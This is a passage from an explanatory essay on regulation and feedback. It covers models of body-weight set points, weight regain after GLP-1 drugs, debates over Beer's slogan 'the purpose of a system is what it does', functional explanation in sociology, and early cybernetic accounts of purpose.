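*I* = *I*₀ + *g*(*r* − *W*)

where *I*₀ is the intake at the target weight. Multiplying out gives (*I*₀ + *gr*) − *gW*, which is the earlier equation with *A* = *I*₀ + *gr*. With *g* = 0.3, a target of 70 kg and an *I*₀ of 12 MJ produce exactly the same meals and weights as a target of 60 kg and an *I*₀ of 15 MJ. So does an appetite that declines with weight and has no target at all. No record of food and weight, however long, could tell them apart, so researchers would have to find the target in the brain or find something that changes it alone.

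*Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (2023) develops the version without a fixed target. One line gives the fat that an animal maintains at each level of food intake, and another gives the amount it chooses to eat at each level of fat. The animal settles where the lines cross. Exercise shifts the first line, so the animal eats more but becomes leaner. The paper uses this model to explain a large set of rodent experiments. The model includes feedback through leptin, so the steady level depends on a regulator.

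### Rising weight and the three models

Average weight has risen in many countries since the 1980s. Speakman and colleagues regard this as the main problem for the set point model, since a strong regulator should have prevented it. They add that people tend to gain weight after starting college, marrying or moving from Asia to a western country. Some researchers answer that such events raise the set point, but Speakman and colleagues object that a level that depends on marital status is hardly a set point.

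This objection is a little hasty, because a regulated value can move, as body temperature does in a fever. But a set point that moves whenever weight moves explains any outcome, so researchers would need to shift people away from their new weight and check whether they return to it. The equation also shows that a regulator can operate throughout a rise in weight. If tempting food adds 1.5 MJ to *A*, weight rises by about 9 kg with *g* = 0 and by about 3 kg with *g* = 0.3.

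Speakman and colleagues discuss a compromise, the *dual intervention point* model. The body responds strongly to weight loss below a lower point and to weight gain above an upper point. Between the two points it responds little or not at all, so weight settles at a level that depends on food, work and habit. The table compares this model with the other two.

| Observation | Set point | Settling point | Dual intervention points |
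|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight has risen | The set point has risen, or the loop has weakened | More food or less activity raises the balance | More food moves people towards their upper points |
| Some people stay thin where food is plentiful | Their set points are low, or their loops work better | They eat less or use more energy | Their upper points are low |
| People without leptin overeat | The brain receives no signal of their fat | Unexplained unless fat affects appetite | The brain reacts as if fat were below the lower point |
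| Extra leptin does little for most people with obesity | They have become resistant to it | Expected, if leptin doesn't control intake | Expected, if leptin acts mainly at the lower point |
| People with obesity struggle to lose even 5 per cent of their weight | Expected | Expected if their habits and surroundings stay the same | Unexpected, since they should be far above the lower point |

People with obesity already have high levels of leptin. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite a trial in which injections raised leptin to 19 times the level in a placebo group, but the resulting weight loss was only moderate and varied widely. This is strong evidence against a simple loop in which more leptin always leads to proportionally less eating. Supporters of a set point reply that obesity makes the brain resistant to leptin. Speakman and others consider this a contrived way to save the model,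 though diabetes mice show that a brain can fail to respond even when leptin is abundant.

Another problem is that leptin also changes with recent meals. Speakman and colleagues compare this to repeatedly pouring hot and cold water on a thermostat's sensor. In one study, three days of fasting reduced leptin by 80 per cent in people of normal weight, far more than their fat could have shrunk in that time. A fall in leptin may therefore work better as a warning of food shortage than as a measure of stored fat.

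Speakman and colleagues also treat genetic influence as evidence against settling points, since genes may account for about 65 per cent of the variation in body mass index (weight relative to height). But genes could change *A* or *a* by influencing appetite or energy use, without setting a target. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues, 2014) includes genetic predisposition in the settling point model for this reason.

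The proposed evolutionary explanation for having a lower and an upper point is that starvation killed animals that were too thin and predators killed those that were too fat. Once human ancestors had weapons and fire, predators mattered less, and random mutations could raise the upper point in some families but not in others. *Obesity*, a 2022 review, adds that the two risks may roughly cancel between these extremes, so natural selection would only weakly favour any one exact weight. In the evolutionary model in *Fatness and fitness* (2016), by contrast, the best level of fat reserves changes with current conditions. These arguments make a wide range between the two points plausible, but they don't show that people have one.

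The dual model is also hard to refute as long as nobody can measure the upper point. In overfeeding studies from the 1980s and 1990s, people with high and low body mass index gained similar amounts. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that so much food was available by then that everyone was already near their upper point. In a study published in 1963, lean people in Edinburgh gained less than people with obesity on a similar surplus, and they suggest that only the lean people were near theirs. They call this interpretation speculative. Because the model can accommodate both results, neither is much evidence for or against it until researchers can locate the upper point in advance.

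### What happens when people stop GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide, tirzepatide and related drugs imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 and reduce appetite. Many people regain weight after they stop, and the SURMOUNT-4 trial shows that stopping is the cause. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* (2026) gives the trial's figures. Participants first lost 20.9 per cent of their weight in 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Those on the placebo gained 14.0 per cent, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5 per cent.

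Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, combined six trials with 3,236 participants. They fitted the share of lost weight that people had regained *t* weeks after stopping with the curve

*R*(*t*) = 75.3(1 − *e*^(−0.0302*t*))

which gives 60 per cent after a year and levels off at about 75 per cent. Half of the eventual regain occurs in the first 23 weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 34 weeks.

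*Weight Regain After GLP-1-Based Therapy Discontinuation* (Quimbayo-Cifuentes, 2026) attributes the regain to weight-defence mechanisms that return when treatment ends. These mechanisms may well contribute, but the regain is weak evidence for them because all three models predict it. In the lake model, the drug reduces the inflow, and the level rises again when the inflow recovers. Budini and colleagues chose their curve partly because it matches simple models in which weight approaches a new steady state.

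The speed of the regain is more informative. If each kilogram uses 0.12 MJ a day instead of 0.17, which is plausible because energy use rises less than proportionally with weight, the passive equation gives a half-life of 23 weeks, the same as Budini and colleagues' estimate. Feedback as strong as the overfed twins' would have restored the weight several times faster. The averages are therefore some evidence against a set point that corrects gains and losses equally strongly, and they fit a zone with little active response rather better. They are not decisive, because the drugs take weeks to leave the body and some participants were probably working hard to keep the weight off, which may have slowed the average regain despite stronger hunger.

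The levelling off at 75 per cent would be more surprising, because all the weight should eventually return if neither the set point nor the person's habits and surroundings had changed. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* (2025) interprets a similar partial regain after semaglutide as a possible change of settling point. But none of the six trials followed people for more than 52 weeks after they stopped, and the plateau is extrapolated beyond that point. The September 2026 meta-analysis *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults* confirms the regain in 8,993 patients but calls for longer follow-up.

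So far, the withdrawal trials mainly rule out the idea that people's bodies generally adopt a lower weight as a new target after a year or so of treatment. To tell a passive system from an active response to lost weight, researchers would need to measure what people eat after treatment stops. In a passive system, intake returns to its old level. In an active one, it should rise above that level and then fall as the weight returns, as it seems to have done in Minnesota.

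### Tests that could separate the models

*Models of body weight and fatness regulation* (Speakman and Hall, 2023) compares seven models, including one in which the apparent regulation is an illusion, and calls for experiments to distinguish them. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose one in which healthy but very thin people and people with obesity would fast, and researchers would then measure how strongly each group compensates. The two groups should respond similarly if there is a set point, but the thin people should respond faster or more strongly if there are dual intervention points, because they are closer to their lower point.

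Existing data give only slight support to the dual model. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people, as the dual model predicts, but other bodily responses to fasting do not clearly favour either model. The food on offer can also make it harder to tell which model is right. In a 2024 study, participants who chose freely from vending machines with 40 foods ate as much after a day of normal meals as after a day of fasting. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues recommend bland food for such tests.

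Some researchers are again looking for an unidentified signal. Lund and colleagues describe experiments in which rats and mice received extra food through a stomach tube. After the tube feeding stopped, the animals kept eating less than usual until their weight returned to normal. Their leptin returned to its usual level within a couple of days, so it could hardly explain the rest of the response unless its effects on the brain lasted much longer than the rise in leptin. But rats with defective leptin receptors went back to overeating within a day. Together, these results suggest that leptin is necessary for the full response but not sufficient. Lund and colleagues suspect that a second hormone limits weight gain.

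## Does a lasting result show what an institution is for?

Physiologists who suspect that something regulates body weight can look for a hormone, but people who suspect a regulator in a ministry or a charity usually have less evidence to work with. When the same bad result recurs year after year, they often infer that somebody must want it. Many of them quote the British management consultant Stafford Beer, who said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Taken literally, this lets people infer a purpose from an outcome without checking whether anything holds the outcome in place.

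### Beer's slogan

Beer used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, with two examples from his own life. A car company supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that other parts of Beer's car failed before his garage could finish the repair. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in spare parts, but to Beer as a customer the arrangement was a system for not supplying them. He also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to catch a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the diesel train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the way.

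Beer admitted that these examples might be absurd, but he thought they supported the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". Quality Digest quotes a similar remark, that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". On this view, a purpose is a description that an observer finds useful. The company's accountant and the stranded motorist can impute different purposes to the same supply of parts, and we can't learn what the managers were thinking from either description.

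This is sound as advice. *POSIWID*, an essay by Gordon Brander in the newsletter Squishy, quotes a 2001 lecture in which Beer said that what a system does is a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". A consultant who hears that a clinic phones every patient after surgery should check whether anyone makes the calls.

Meadows gave similar advice: "Purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals." She recommended watching a system for a while to see how it behaves. But this can mislead, as her own example of policy resistance in Romania shows. Someone who watched only the birth rate in the early 1980s would have concluded that the system's purpose was 2.2 children per woman, which neither the families nor the government wanted.

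Other writers use the slogan to make a claim about designers. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do". This claim is much stronger than Beer's point about observers. Designers have intentions, so the claim needs evidence of what they intended as well as a record of outputs.

### Scott Alexander's objections

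The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the slogan implies obviously false claims, and he gave four examples. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a long stalemate with Russia. The purpose of the British government would be to propose a controversial sentencing policy and drop it after protests, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide.

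The examples fail for different reasons. The hospital falls short because cancer is hard to cure, while the buses emit carbon dioxide as a by-product of carrying people. The British government changes course because rival factions gain and lose influence. The stalemate is the only one of the four in which somebody clearly works to undo every change, since each army fights harder where the other advances. The front line stays where it is because two sides with different targets both push, as with the temperature in the shared office. The stalemate would be a good example of an actively maintained outcome, even though neither army wants it.

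Alexander also searched social media for uses of the slogan. Most people praised it without applying it to anything. Those who did apply it nearly always picked an institution's worst effect and declared it the true purpose. In a follow-up post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he accepted the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a more important hidden purpose. Many commenters had taken the slogan to mean this. He objected that the slogan presents a hidden purpose as the only possible explanation.

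Some readers defended Beer's narrower claim that there is no point in saying a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that the agency is trying to prevent infiltration will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, they would have no idea what the agency will do next. The stated purpose therefore helps predict what people will attempt, even when it is useless for predicting the results.

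This reply works because an observer can check for attempts. If an agency never questioned its staff after a breach, we would have reason to doubt its stated purpose, however often it succeeded.

### A cure rate that nobody defends

The hospital is Alexander's best case, because its result could last for years. One commenter argued that a hospital with a given budget, number of doctors and set of approved drugs is designed to cure 66 per cent of its patients, and that one designed to cure 99 per cent would look completely different.

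Alexander had sat in on hospital administration meetings as a junior representative. The only redesign he could think of was to get more money, which every hospital has already considered. Neither insurers nor donors will pay more. At the national level, Congress and the president weigh health care against their other priorities. Only the whole country, treated as one system, could have chosen 99 per cent, and he saw little use in a principle that could not analyse anything smaller.

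He then compared the predictions of the two proposed purposes. If the hospital is trying to cure as many patients as it can afford to, it will eventually adopt any cheap and easy change that raises the cure rate. If its purpose is to cure 66 per cent, it should be just as interested in proposals to lower the rate when it rises above that. In Alexander's imagined example, the hospital is on track to reach 70 per cent, and the managers would fire anyone who suggested returning to 66 by getting a recovering alcoholic on the staff to start drinking again.

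This is a version of Powers's test. Suppose a new drug would raise the cure rate from 66 to 70 per cent if nobody opposed the change. If something regulated the rate with a loop gain of 9, as in the heated room, the rate would rise only to 66.4 per cent. In Alexander's hospital it rises to 70 and stays there. The managers would act if the rate fell to 60, but once it had reached 70 they would also act if it fell to 66, so they are not defending a particular rate. The rate has lasted because the difficulty of the disease and the size of the budget have not changed, so no regulator is needed to explain it.

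Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten pictured the hospital settling into a niche where it cures as many people as it can without spending too much. This fits Alexander's account because it describes a settling point. It would be regulation only if somebody responded to better results in a way that undid them. For example, insurers might cut their payments whenever the cure rate rose, until the hospital could no longer afford enough nurses. The rate would then end up near 66 per cent even though the managers would welcome 70. Establishing whether insurers do this would require evidence about their payments, not just a steady cure rate.

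The longer record supports Alexander. According to the American Cancer Society, about 49 per cent of Americans diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s survived for five years, after allowing for other causes of death. For recent diagnoses, the figure is about 70 per cent. Part of this rise comes from earlier diagnosis, which lengthens survival after diagnosis even when it does not delay death. But treatments also improved, and nobody tried to restore the old rate.

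The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a related test, based on the Catholic principle of double effect. Under that principle, an act with a bad side effect can be permissible if the agent does not intend that effect. She asked whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. She thought the cancer hospital would, but the US law requiring environmental reviews would not. Alexander liked the test but wondered who would do the switching. For example, it is unclear what "the charity" wants if its donors, board and junior staff would all agree to stop paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not.

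Powers's test avoids this problem because it depends only on what people do. If the board cuts the chief executive's salary, an investigator can check whether anyone acts to restore it and whether the action succeeds, without deciding whose wishes count as the charity's.

### Opposed groups in San Francisco

A reader of Alexander's post had heard that charities in San Francisco receive a lot of money to solve homelessness, yet homelessness has become worse after billions of dollars of spending. The reader thought the slogan was meant for cases like this. Alexander disagreed. As he understood it, some groups try to build shelters, while others defend homeless people's rights and try to stop the police from forcing them into shelters. Both kinds of group do what they say they do, but their efforts cancel out, which prolongs homelessness. He thought that treating them as a single system with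 the purpose of preserving homelessness made the situation harder to understand.

He is right that nobody in his account aims to preserve homelessness. But opposed efforts that cancelled out also held the shared office at 20 °C, so his account might describe a regulating loop rather than rule one out, depending on what each group responds to.

If neither group's effort depended on the number of homeless people, their efforts would stay in balance only by chance. Suppose that 100 people a month leave the streets and 105 arrive, however many are already there. The number then grows by 60 a year, or 600 in ten years. San Francisco officially counted 8,035 homeless people in 2019, 7,754 in 2022 and 8,323 in 2024. Three counts in five years are too few to show that anything is holding the number steady, because a small imbalance could easily go unnoticed in that time.

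The two machines in the office both respond to the temperature. In Alexander's account, however, shelter builders seem to respond to the number of people on the streets, and rights groups to what the police do. If falling rents allowed 1,000 people to move off the streets and into flats, no group in his account would try to put them back. If the police instead forced the same number into shelters, the rights groups would go to court.

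The negative feedback in Alexander's account regulates the use of force rather than homelessness. It might keep forced moves rare for decades, and homelessness could persist partly as a by-product. A reformer who thought the groups were defending homelessness itself would expect them to fight cheaper housing too, and might waste years preparing for that fight.

Court decisions provide a possible test of whether lawsuits kept many people on San Francisco's streets. In December 2022, in a case brought by the Coalition on Homelessness, a federal judge restricted the city's power to clear encampments while it lacked enough shelter beds. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a case from Grants Pass, Oregon, that cities may punish people for sleeping outdoors even if no shelter is available. That ruling removed the main legal basis for the restriction, for reasons unrelated to San Francisco.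 If the lawsuits had kept many people on the streets, the number there should afterwards have fallen faster than in similar cities where courts had never imposed such limits. Researchers would have to count people in jail or in neighbouring towns separately, because people who leave the streets have not necessarily found homes.

### Incentives and rewards

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, the writer Aashish Reddy argues that Alexander chose unusually favourable examples. Reddy concedes that the slogan fails when a problem is simply hard, as with cancer or a war against a powerful enemy, but argues that it works better where an institution's own incentives produce the result. The British civil service, for example, may describe its goal as delivering rapid change, but it rewards caution, and it could get different results by rewarding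 something else.

Part of this dispute is about the word "purpose", which Alexander treats as a synonym of "goal". Reddy answers that goals belong to individuals with minds, whereas a system can have a purpose without a mind, as a bird's wings have the purpose of flight. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often have conflicting goals, and an average of them might be a goal that nobody holds. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten added a distinction from American legal theory between a legislature's *intent* and a law's *purpose*. The intent is what the legislators actually wanted, which may have been campaign money from hospital lobbyists. The purpose is the reason that a sensible, public-spirited legislator would have had for passing the law. By these definitions, what a system does is evidence of intent, so the slogan says "purpose" where it should say "intent".

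Reddy's distinction between hard problems and bad incentives is more useful than the argument about vocabulary. But showing that an institution could change does not show that anything keeps it as it is. A ministry may keep rewarding caution for thirty years because no minister has rewritten the promotion rules. To infer more than inertia, we would need to see someone change the rules and others respond by restoring the old behaviour.

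*The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes its title as a replacement for Beer's slogan. The author had worked at Meta, whose stated mission was to connect people, and reports that managers there judged employees by how much time they got users to spend looking at screens and clicking on ads. At Google Search, where the author also worked, managers mainly rewarded employees for making the search engine more useful. Police departments presumably don't reward officers for shooting innocent people, so by this definition such shootings are not the departments' purpose.

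Rewards are a better guide than results to what an institution is for because they help to predict how people will respond. If a company pays its engineers to increase time on screen and that time falls, they will probably try to raise it again. The reward is then part of a feedback loop, and an investigator can often find it in a written evaluation policy. According to robotelvis, rewards also help to separate three reasons an institution may keep causing some harm, which look alike from outside: its staff don't care, they cannot do their work without causing it, or they are trying to stop and have not yet worked out how. If managers reward people for reducing the harm, indifference becomes an unlikely explanation.

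But managers can also reward the wrong thing by mistake. A hospital that pays doctors for short waiting lists may get short lists and sicker patients. One commenter on the post raised this objection and added that a reward at one level can serve an aim at another. For example, a political party rewards its fundraisers for donations because it needs money to win elections. The author replied that a higher goal counts as the real purpose only if the organization also rewards progress towards it, or at least tracks the damage a narrow measure might do. This seems too strict, because people can sincerely pursue a goal and still design bad incentives for it. A reward is therefore better evidence of what they encourage than of what they want.

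Another commenter suggested that the purpose of a system is whatever it does that helps it continue. New York keeps paying for buses because they carry passengers, while their exhaust does nothing to bring about more buses. This definition separates the service from the side effect without anyone having to know what the transport department intends. robotelvis found the suggestion fascinating but objected that people can easily invent a story about how almost any harm helps an organization survive.

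Brander's essay on Beer makes the broader claim that once a system is under selection pressure, its purpose is to survive, because systems that do not put their own survival first soon disappear. But things can last for other reasons, as the quartz on the beach does. An institution may survive because a constitution protects it or because abolishing it would take more effort than anyone wants to spend. Brander partly retracts the claim a few lines later, calling it a tautology that the things that continue are the things that can continue.

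### Merton and Stinchcombe

Sociologists had been working on these questions long before the blog argument. The commenter's proposal about the buses is a *functional explanation*, which explains why something exists or persists by its effects.

In a 1949 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton separated *manifest functions*, which the people involved intend and recognize, from *latent functions*, which they neither intend nor recognize. The Hopi of Arizona, for example, held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies do not affect the weather, but Merton pointed out that they strengthened the group by bringing its scattered members together for a shared activity. An observer who missed this effect might dismiss the ceremonies as a superstition that somehow survives.

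Merton's account of American political machines comes closer to explaining why an institution persists. In many cities, a party boss and his local agents traded jobs and favours for votes. Reformers kept throwing corrupt bosses out, and new ones kept appearing. Merton observed that the machine gave poor people food, work and help with the law, quickly and without the humiliating questions that official charities asked. It also did favours for businesses. He argued that as long as nobody else met these needs, removing the boss would leave a demand that another machine could meet.

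Merton's explanation can be tested, because it implies that political machines should have found it harder to return after a reform where the city government had begun to provide the same help itself. There is no comparable argument for the rain ceremonies. They may well strengthen the group, but Merton does not show that people keep performing them because of this effect. He warned against assuming that every lasting custom is useful, and insisted that sociologists also look for harmful effects and for other arrangements that could do the same job. Even so, "latent function" became an easy label for any effect that nobody had mentioned before.

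In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), Arthur Stinchcombe set out what the missing link would have to be. His scheme has three elements:

- a structure, *S*, such as a custom or an organization
- a variable, *H*, that *S* helps to keep steady
- a pressure, *T*, that would disturb *H* if nothing opposed it

The structure *S* keeps *H* steady against the pressure, and the steadiness of *H* causes *S* to continue. Without that second causal link, *S* merely has a useful effect.

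The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of fishing in the Trobriand Islands fits the scheme. Islanders who fished in the calm inner lagoon used no magic, while those who fished in the open sea, where the catch was uncertain and the trip dangerous, performed elaborate rituals. If the rituals reduced fear, the danger is *T*, the fishermen's calm is *H* and the ritual is *S*. Fishermen who felt calmer after a ritual had a reason to repeat it, even if they would have explained it differently.

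If fear works like the temperature of the heated room, the amount of ritual should vary greatly with the danger, while the fishermen's fear should vary little. The difference between lagoon and open sea is the right kind of evidence, though the two groups of fishermen could have differed in other ways.

The room also shows why both halves of Stinchcombe's loop matter. A boiler that burns more gas on cold nights regulates the temperature, but the house still has a boiler after twenty years because the occupants like being warm and so pay for repairs. Through them, the warmth sustains the boiler that produces it. If the landlord had signed a maintenance contract he could not cancel, the boiler would regulate the room just as well, but the warmth would not explain why the boiler was still there.

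Stinchcombe thought functional explanations were most promising when different actions keep producing the same result, as when Romanian families switched from abortion to contraception. Those families knew what they were trying to achieve, so the example also shows that the causal loop Stinchcombe described can include people's intentions.

### Elster's conditions and Cohen's reply

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster thought that social scientists had become far too ready to accept functional explanations. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he allowed that an effect *Y* on a group *Z* can explain an institution or practice *X*, but only under five conditions:

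1. *Y* is an effect of *X*.
2. *Y* benefits *Z*.
3. The people who produce *X* do not intend *Y*.
4. The members of *Z* do not recognize *Y*, or at least do not recognize that *X* causes it.
5. *Y* keeps *X* going through a causal loop that runs through *Z*.

Elster's main complaint was that writers often showed that an institution had an effect that benefited some group, then took for granted that this effect sustained the institution through feedback. A Marxist might show that some policy benefits capitalists and conclude that this is why the policy exists. But a policy can benefit capitalists by accident and last for other reasons.

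The third and fourth conditions exclude cases that have a simpler explanation. If officials keep a practice because they know it brings in money, we can explain the practice by their intentions. The stories people tell with Beer's slogan often describe hidden motives like this, so they need evidence of those motives.

Competition between firms was one of the few cases Elster accepted. Suppose firms set prices by various rules of thumb, and nobody knows which rule is best. A firm that happens to use a good rule makes more profit, grows, and buys up or displaces its competitors. After a while most firms use the good rule, although none of them chose it because it was good. The rule spreads because its effect, profit, helps the firms that use it survive and grow. Elster doubted that markets usually stay the same long enough for this process to finish.

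The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanations against Elster's demand for a mechanism. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that a feature often exists because it *would* have a certain effect. Such a law might state that whenever larger factories would make an industry's goods cheaper, its factories tend to grow. If factories grew in many industries where size brings savings, but not in industries where it doesn't, we would have good reason to think that they grow because of the savings. We could know this before finding out whether managers planned the growth or competition eliminated the small producers.

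Cohen took a precedent from biology. Long before Darwin explained how such an effect could have shaped the bird, naturalists had good evidence that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. It would have been unreasonable to make them wait for Darwin's explanation in 1859 before saying so.

Elster answered that such a correlation may be spurious, because a third factor could produce both the potential benefit and the feature. For instance, a new technology might make large factories cheaper to run and, for a separate reason, attract investors who prefer large projects. Cohen replied that this problem arises for every causal claim. Researchers deal with it by comparing more cases and ruling out the third factors they can think of, and they accept many causal claims without a complete account of the mechanism.

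Cohen seems right about what can count as evidence. But his method needs many comparable cases, and people usually apply Beer's slogan to a single agency they are angry with. A correlation is hard to establish from one case, and evidence of the mechanism is often the only kind available. Elster's conditions are therefore the better guide to such accusations in practice, even if they are too strict as a definition.

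### Does an agency preserve the problem it treats?

Commenters on Alexander's post cited the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy. One argued that an organization set up to solve a problem such as homelessness employs people who have an interest in prolonging it, because solving it would leave the organization with no reason to exist. Pournelle's own law was somewhat different. He divided the people in any bureaucracy into those who work for its goals and those who work for the organization itself, and held that the second group always ends up in control. Such leaders might preserve the problem, but they might also neglect it or write too many rules.

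On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the commenters' version by asking whether crime would fall if a city abolished its police, because the police have an incentive to preserve it. He also asks whether there would be fewer fires without fire departments, or fewer cancer deaths without doctors. He thinks the argument is probably true in some cases, but not in nearly enough to be a law. In his view, drug abuse continues because fentanyl is extremely addictive, and the doctors he knows who treat drug abuse are mostly good people in a difficult situation.

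These questions refute the claim that such agencies make the problems they work on worse than they would be with no agency. A more careful critic could say that the agency does some good but leaves the problem larger than a better-run agency would. Changing how the police department works might test that claim, but closing it would not.

The table applies Elster's conditions to a homelessness agency. Critics accuse the agency of preferring temporary shelter to permanent housing because shelter keeps up its caseload.

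| Elster's condition | What it means for the agency | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* is an effect of *X* | Relying on temporary shelter leaves more people homeless than permanent housing would at the same cost | Results in similar cities, or trials that assign people to one or the other at random |
| *Y* benefits *Z* | The staff gain when more people are homeless | Budgets and jobs after the number changes for outside reasons, such as a fall in rents |
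| Nobody intends *Y* | The agency did not choose shelters in order to keep people homeless | Minutes, emails and the reasons that people gave at the time |
| *Z* does not recognize *Y* or its cause | The staff do not see that the shelters prolong homelessness | Their reactions when researchers show them the results |
| *Y* keeps *X* going | The income from a large caseload pays for more temporary shelter | Whether the practice declines where funding no longer depends on the caseload |

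Most accusations cover only the first two rows, that the problem has lasted and that the agency depends on it to survive. A small model shows that an agency can produce exactly the same record even when its staff do their best to solve the problem.

Suppose that 100 people become homeless every month, that the city pays the agency $1,000 a month for each homeless person, and that rehousing one person costs $20,000. With *N* homeless people, the agency receives $1,000*N* a month and rehouses *N*/20 people. The number therefore changes each month by

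100 − *N*/20

and settles at 2,000. The agency then spends $2 million a month and rehouses 100 people, and 100 others take their place.

Now a donor pays for homes for 500 people, so *N* falls to 1,500. The agency's budget drops to $1.5 million, it can rehouse only 75 people a month, and *N* starts to rise by 25 a month. After a little over a year, half of the improvement has gone. The staff rehouse as many people as they can pay for, but homelessness returns to its old level because the city's funding rule cuts the agency's budget when *N* falls. An observer who saw this return, and saw the agency do less whenever the problem shrank, would seem to have strong evidence that the staff protect their caseload.

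An investigator can look at results per dollar to tell the two explanations apart. In the model, the agency rehouses one person for every $20,000, whether 2,000 people are homeless or 1,500. Staff protecting their caseload would rehouse fewer people per dollar as the number fell. The comparison has to allow for how hard people are to house, because a donor may have helped the easiest cases first, and the remaining people may cost more to house.

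The city could also fix the budget at $2 million for several years, regardless of the number. In the model, the agency would then keep rehousing 100 people a month after the donation, so the number would stay at 1,500. If the number still went back to 2,000, the funding rule could not explain the return. Critics would then have a better case against the staff, though the city would first have to rule out that the low number had attracted people from elsewhere or led landlords to evict more tenants.

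A different arrangement could meet all five of Elster's conditions. Suppose a city pays many small charities for each night someone sleeps in one of their beds. A charity that is good at finding people permanent homes empties its beds, loses income and may have to close. One that offers a clean bed and little else stays full. After ten years, most of the surviving charities offer little more than temporary beds, and more people are homeless than if the others had survived. Nobody planned this, and everyone who works at the charities may be trying to help. The payments have selected the charities as competition selects firms in Elster's example.

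Alexander's point that the people he knows are mostly good is therefore evidence against deliberate sabotage, but not against this kind of selection. Closure records would be more informative. If the charities that rehoused the most people were also the most likely to close, and if paying for permanent placements reversed the pattern, the functional explanation would be well supported. Even before anyone examined the closures, researchers could use Cohen's method to compare many cities that pay in different ways and check whether temporary beds are common mainly where they are profitable. They would have to allow for rents, because a city with expensive housing might choose to pay by the night and also have trouble finding people permanent homes.

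The second condition is often the weakest part of an accusation, because an organization may be able to keep its income without its original problem. According to National Fire Protection Association surveys, the number of fires in the United States fell by more than half between 1980 and 2010, yet fire departments employed far more career firefighters in 2010 than in the mid-1980s. The departments had taken on other work, especially medical emergencies.

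The choice was starker for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It raised large sums from small donations and paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955 and largely removed the foundation's reason for existing. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects, and it still operates as the March of Dimes. Its leaders clearly wanted it to survive, as Pournelle's law would predict, but this gave them a reason to find a new problem once they had helped to defeat polio.

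## Does a regulator have a goal?

An investigator can question a charity's leaders or read their minutes to find out what they are trying to do, but can do neither with a torpedo. Yet Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which became a founding text of cybernetics, that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, whatever its makers want.

### Purpose as negative feedback

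Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs and to ignore its internal structure. They divided behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is *active* if the object, unlike a thrown stone, supplies the energy itself. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal guides the next movement.

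"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that every machine is purposeful. A clock moves in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose, but its movement leads to no particular final condition. A roulette wheel is not purposeful either, since its designers want it to favour no final position.

The paper is inconsistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the prey starts the strike, whereas a torpedo receives signals from its target all the way.

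The comparison between machines and organisms was fruitful. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that a machine under feedback can overshoot its target and swing more and more widely as it corrects itself. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect on voluntary movement. He immediately described purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. A patient who lifts a glass of water seems normal at rest, but the hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three therefore suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in such movements. Their hypothesis depends only on the theory of feedback loops, not on calling the torpedo purposeful.

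### Taylor's reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that under them a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. Nahas reports two more of his counterexamples. If a clock happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, its running would count as purposeful because it would reach a definite correlation in time with another event. A roulette wheel would count as purposeful if somebody added a weight that made it stop in the same place every time.

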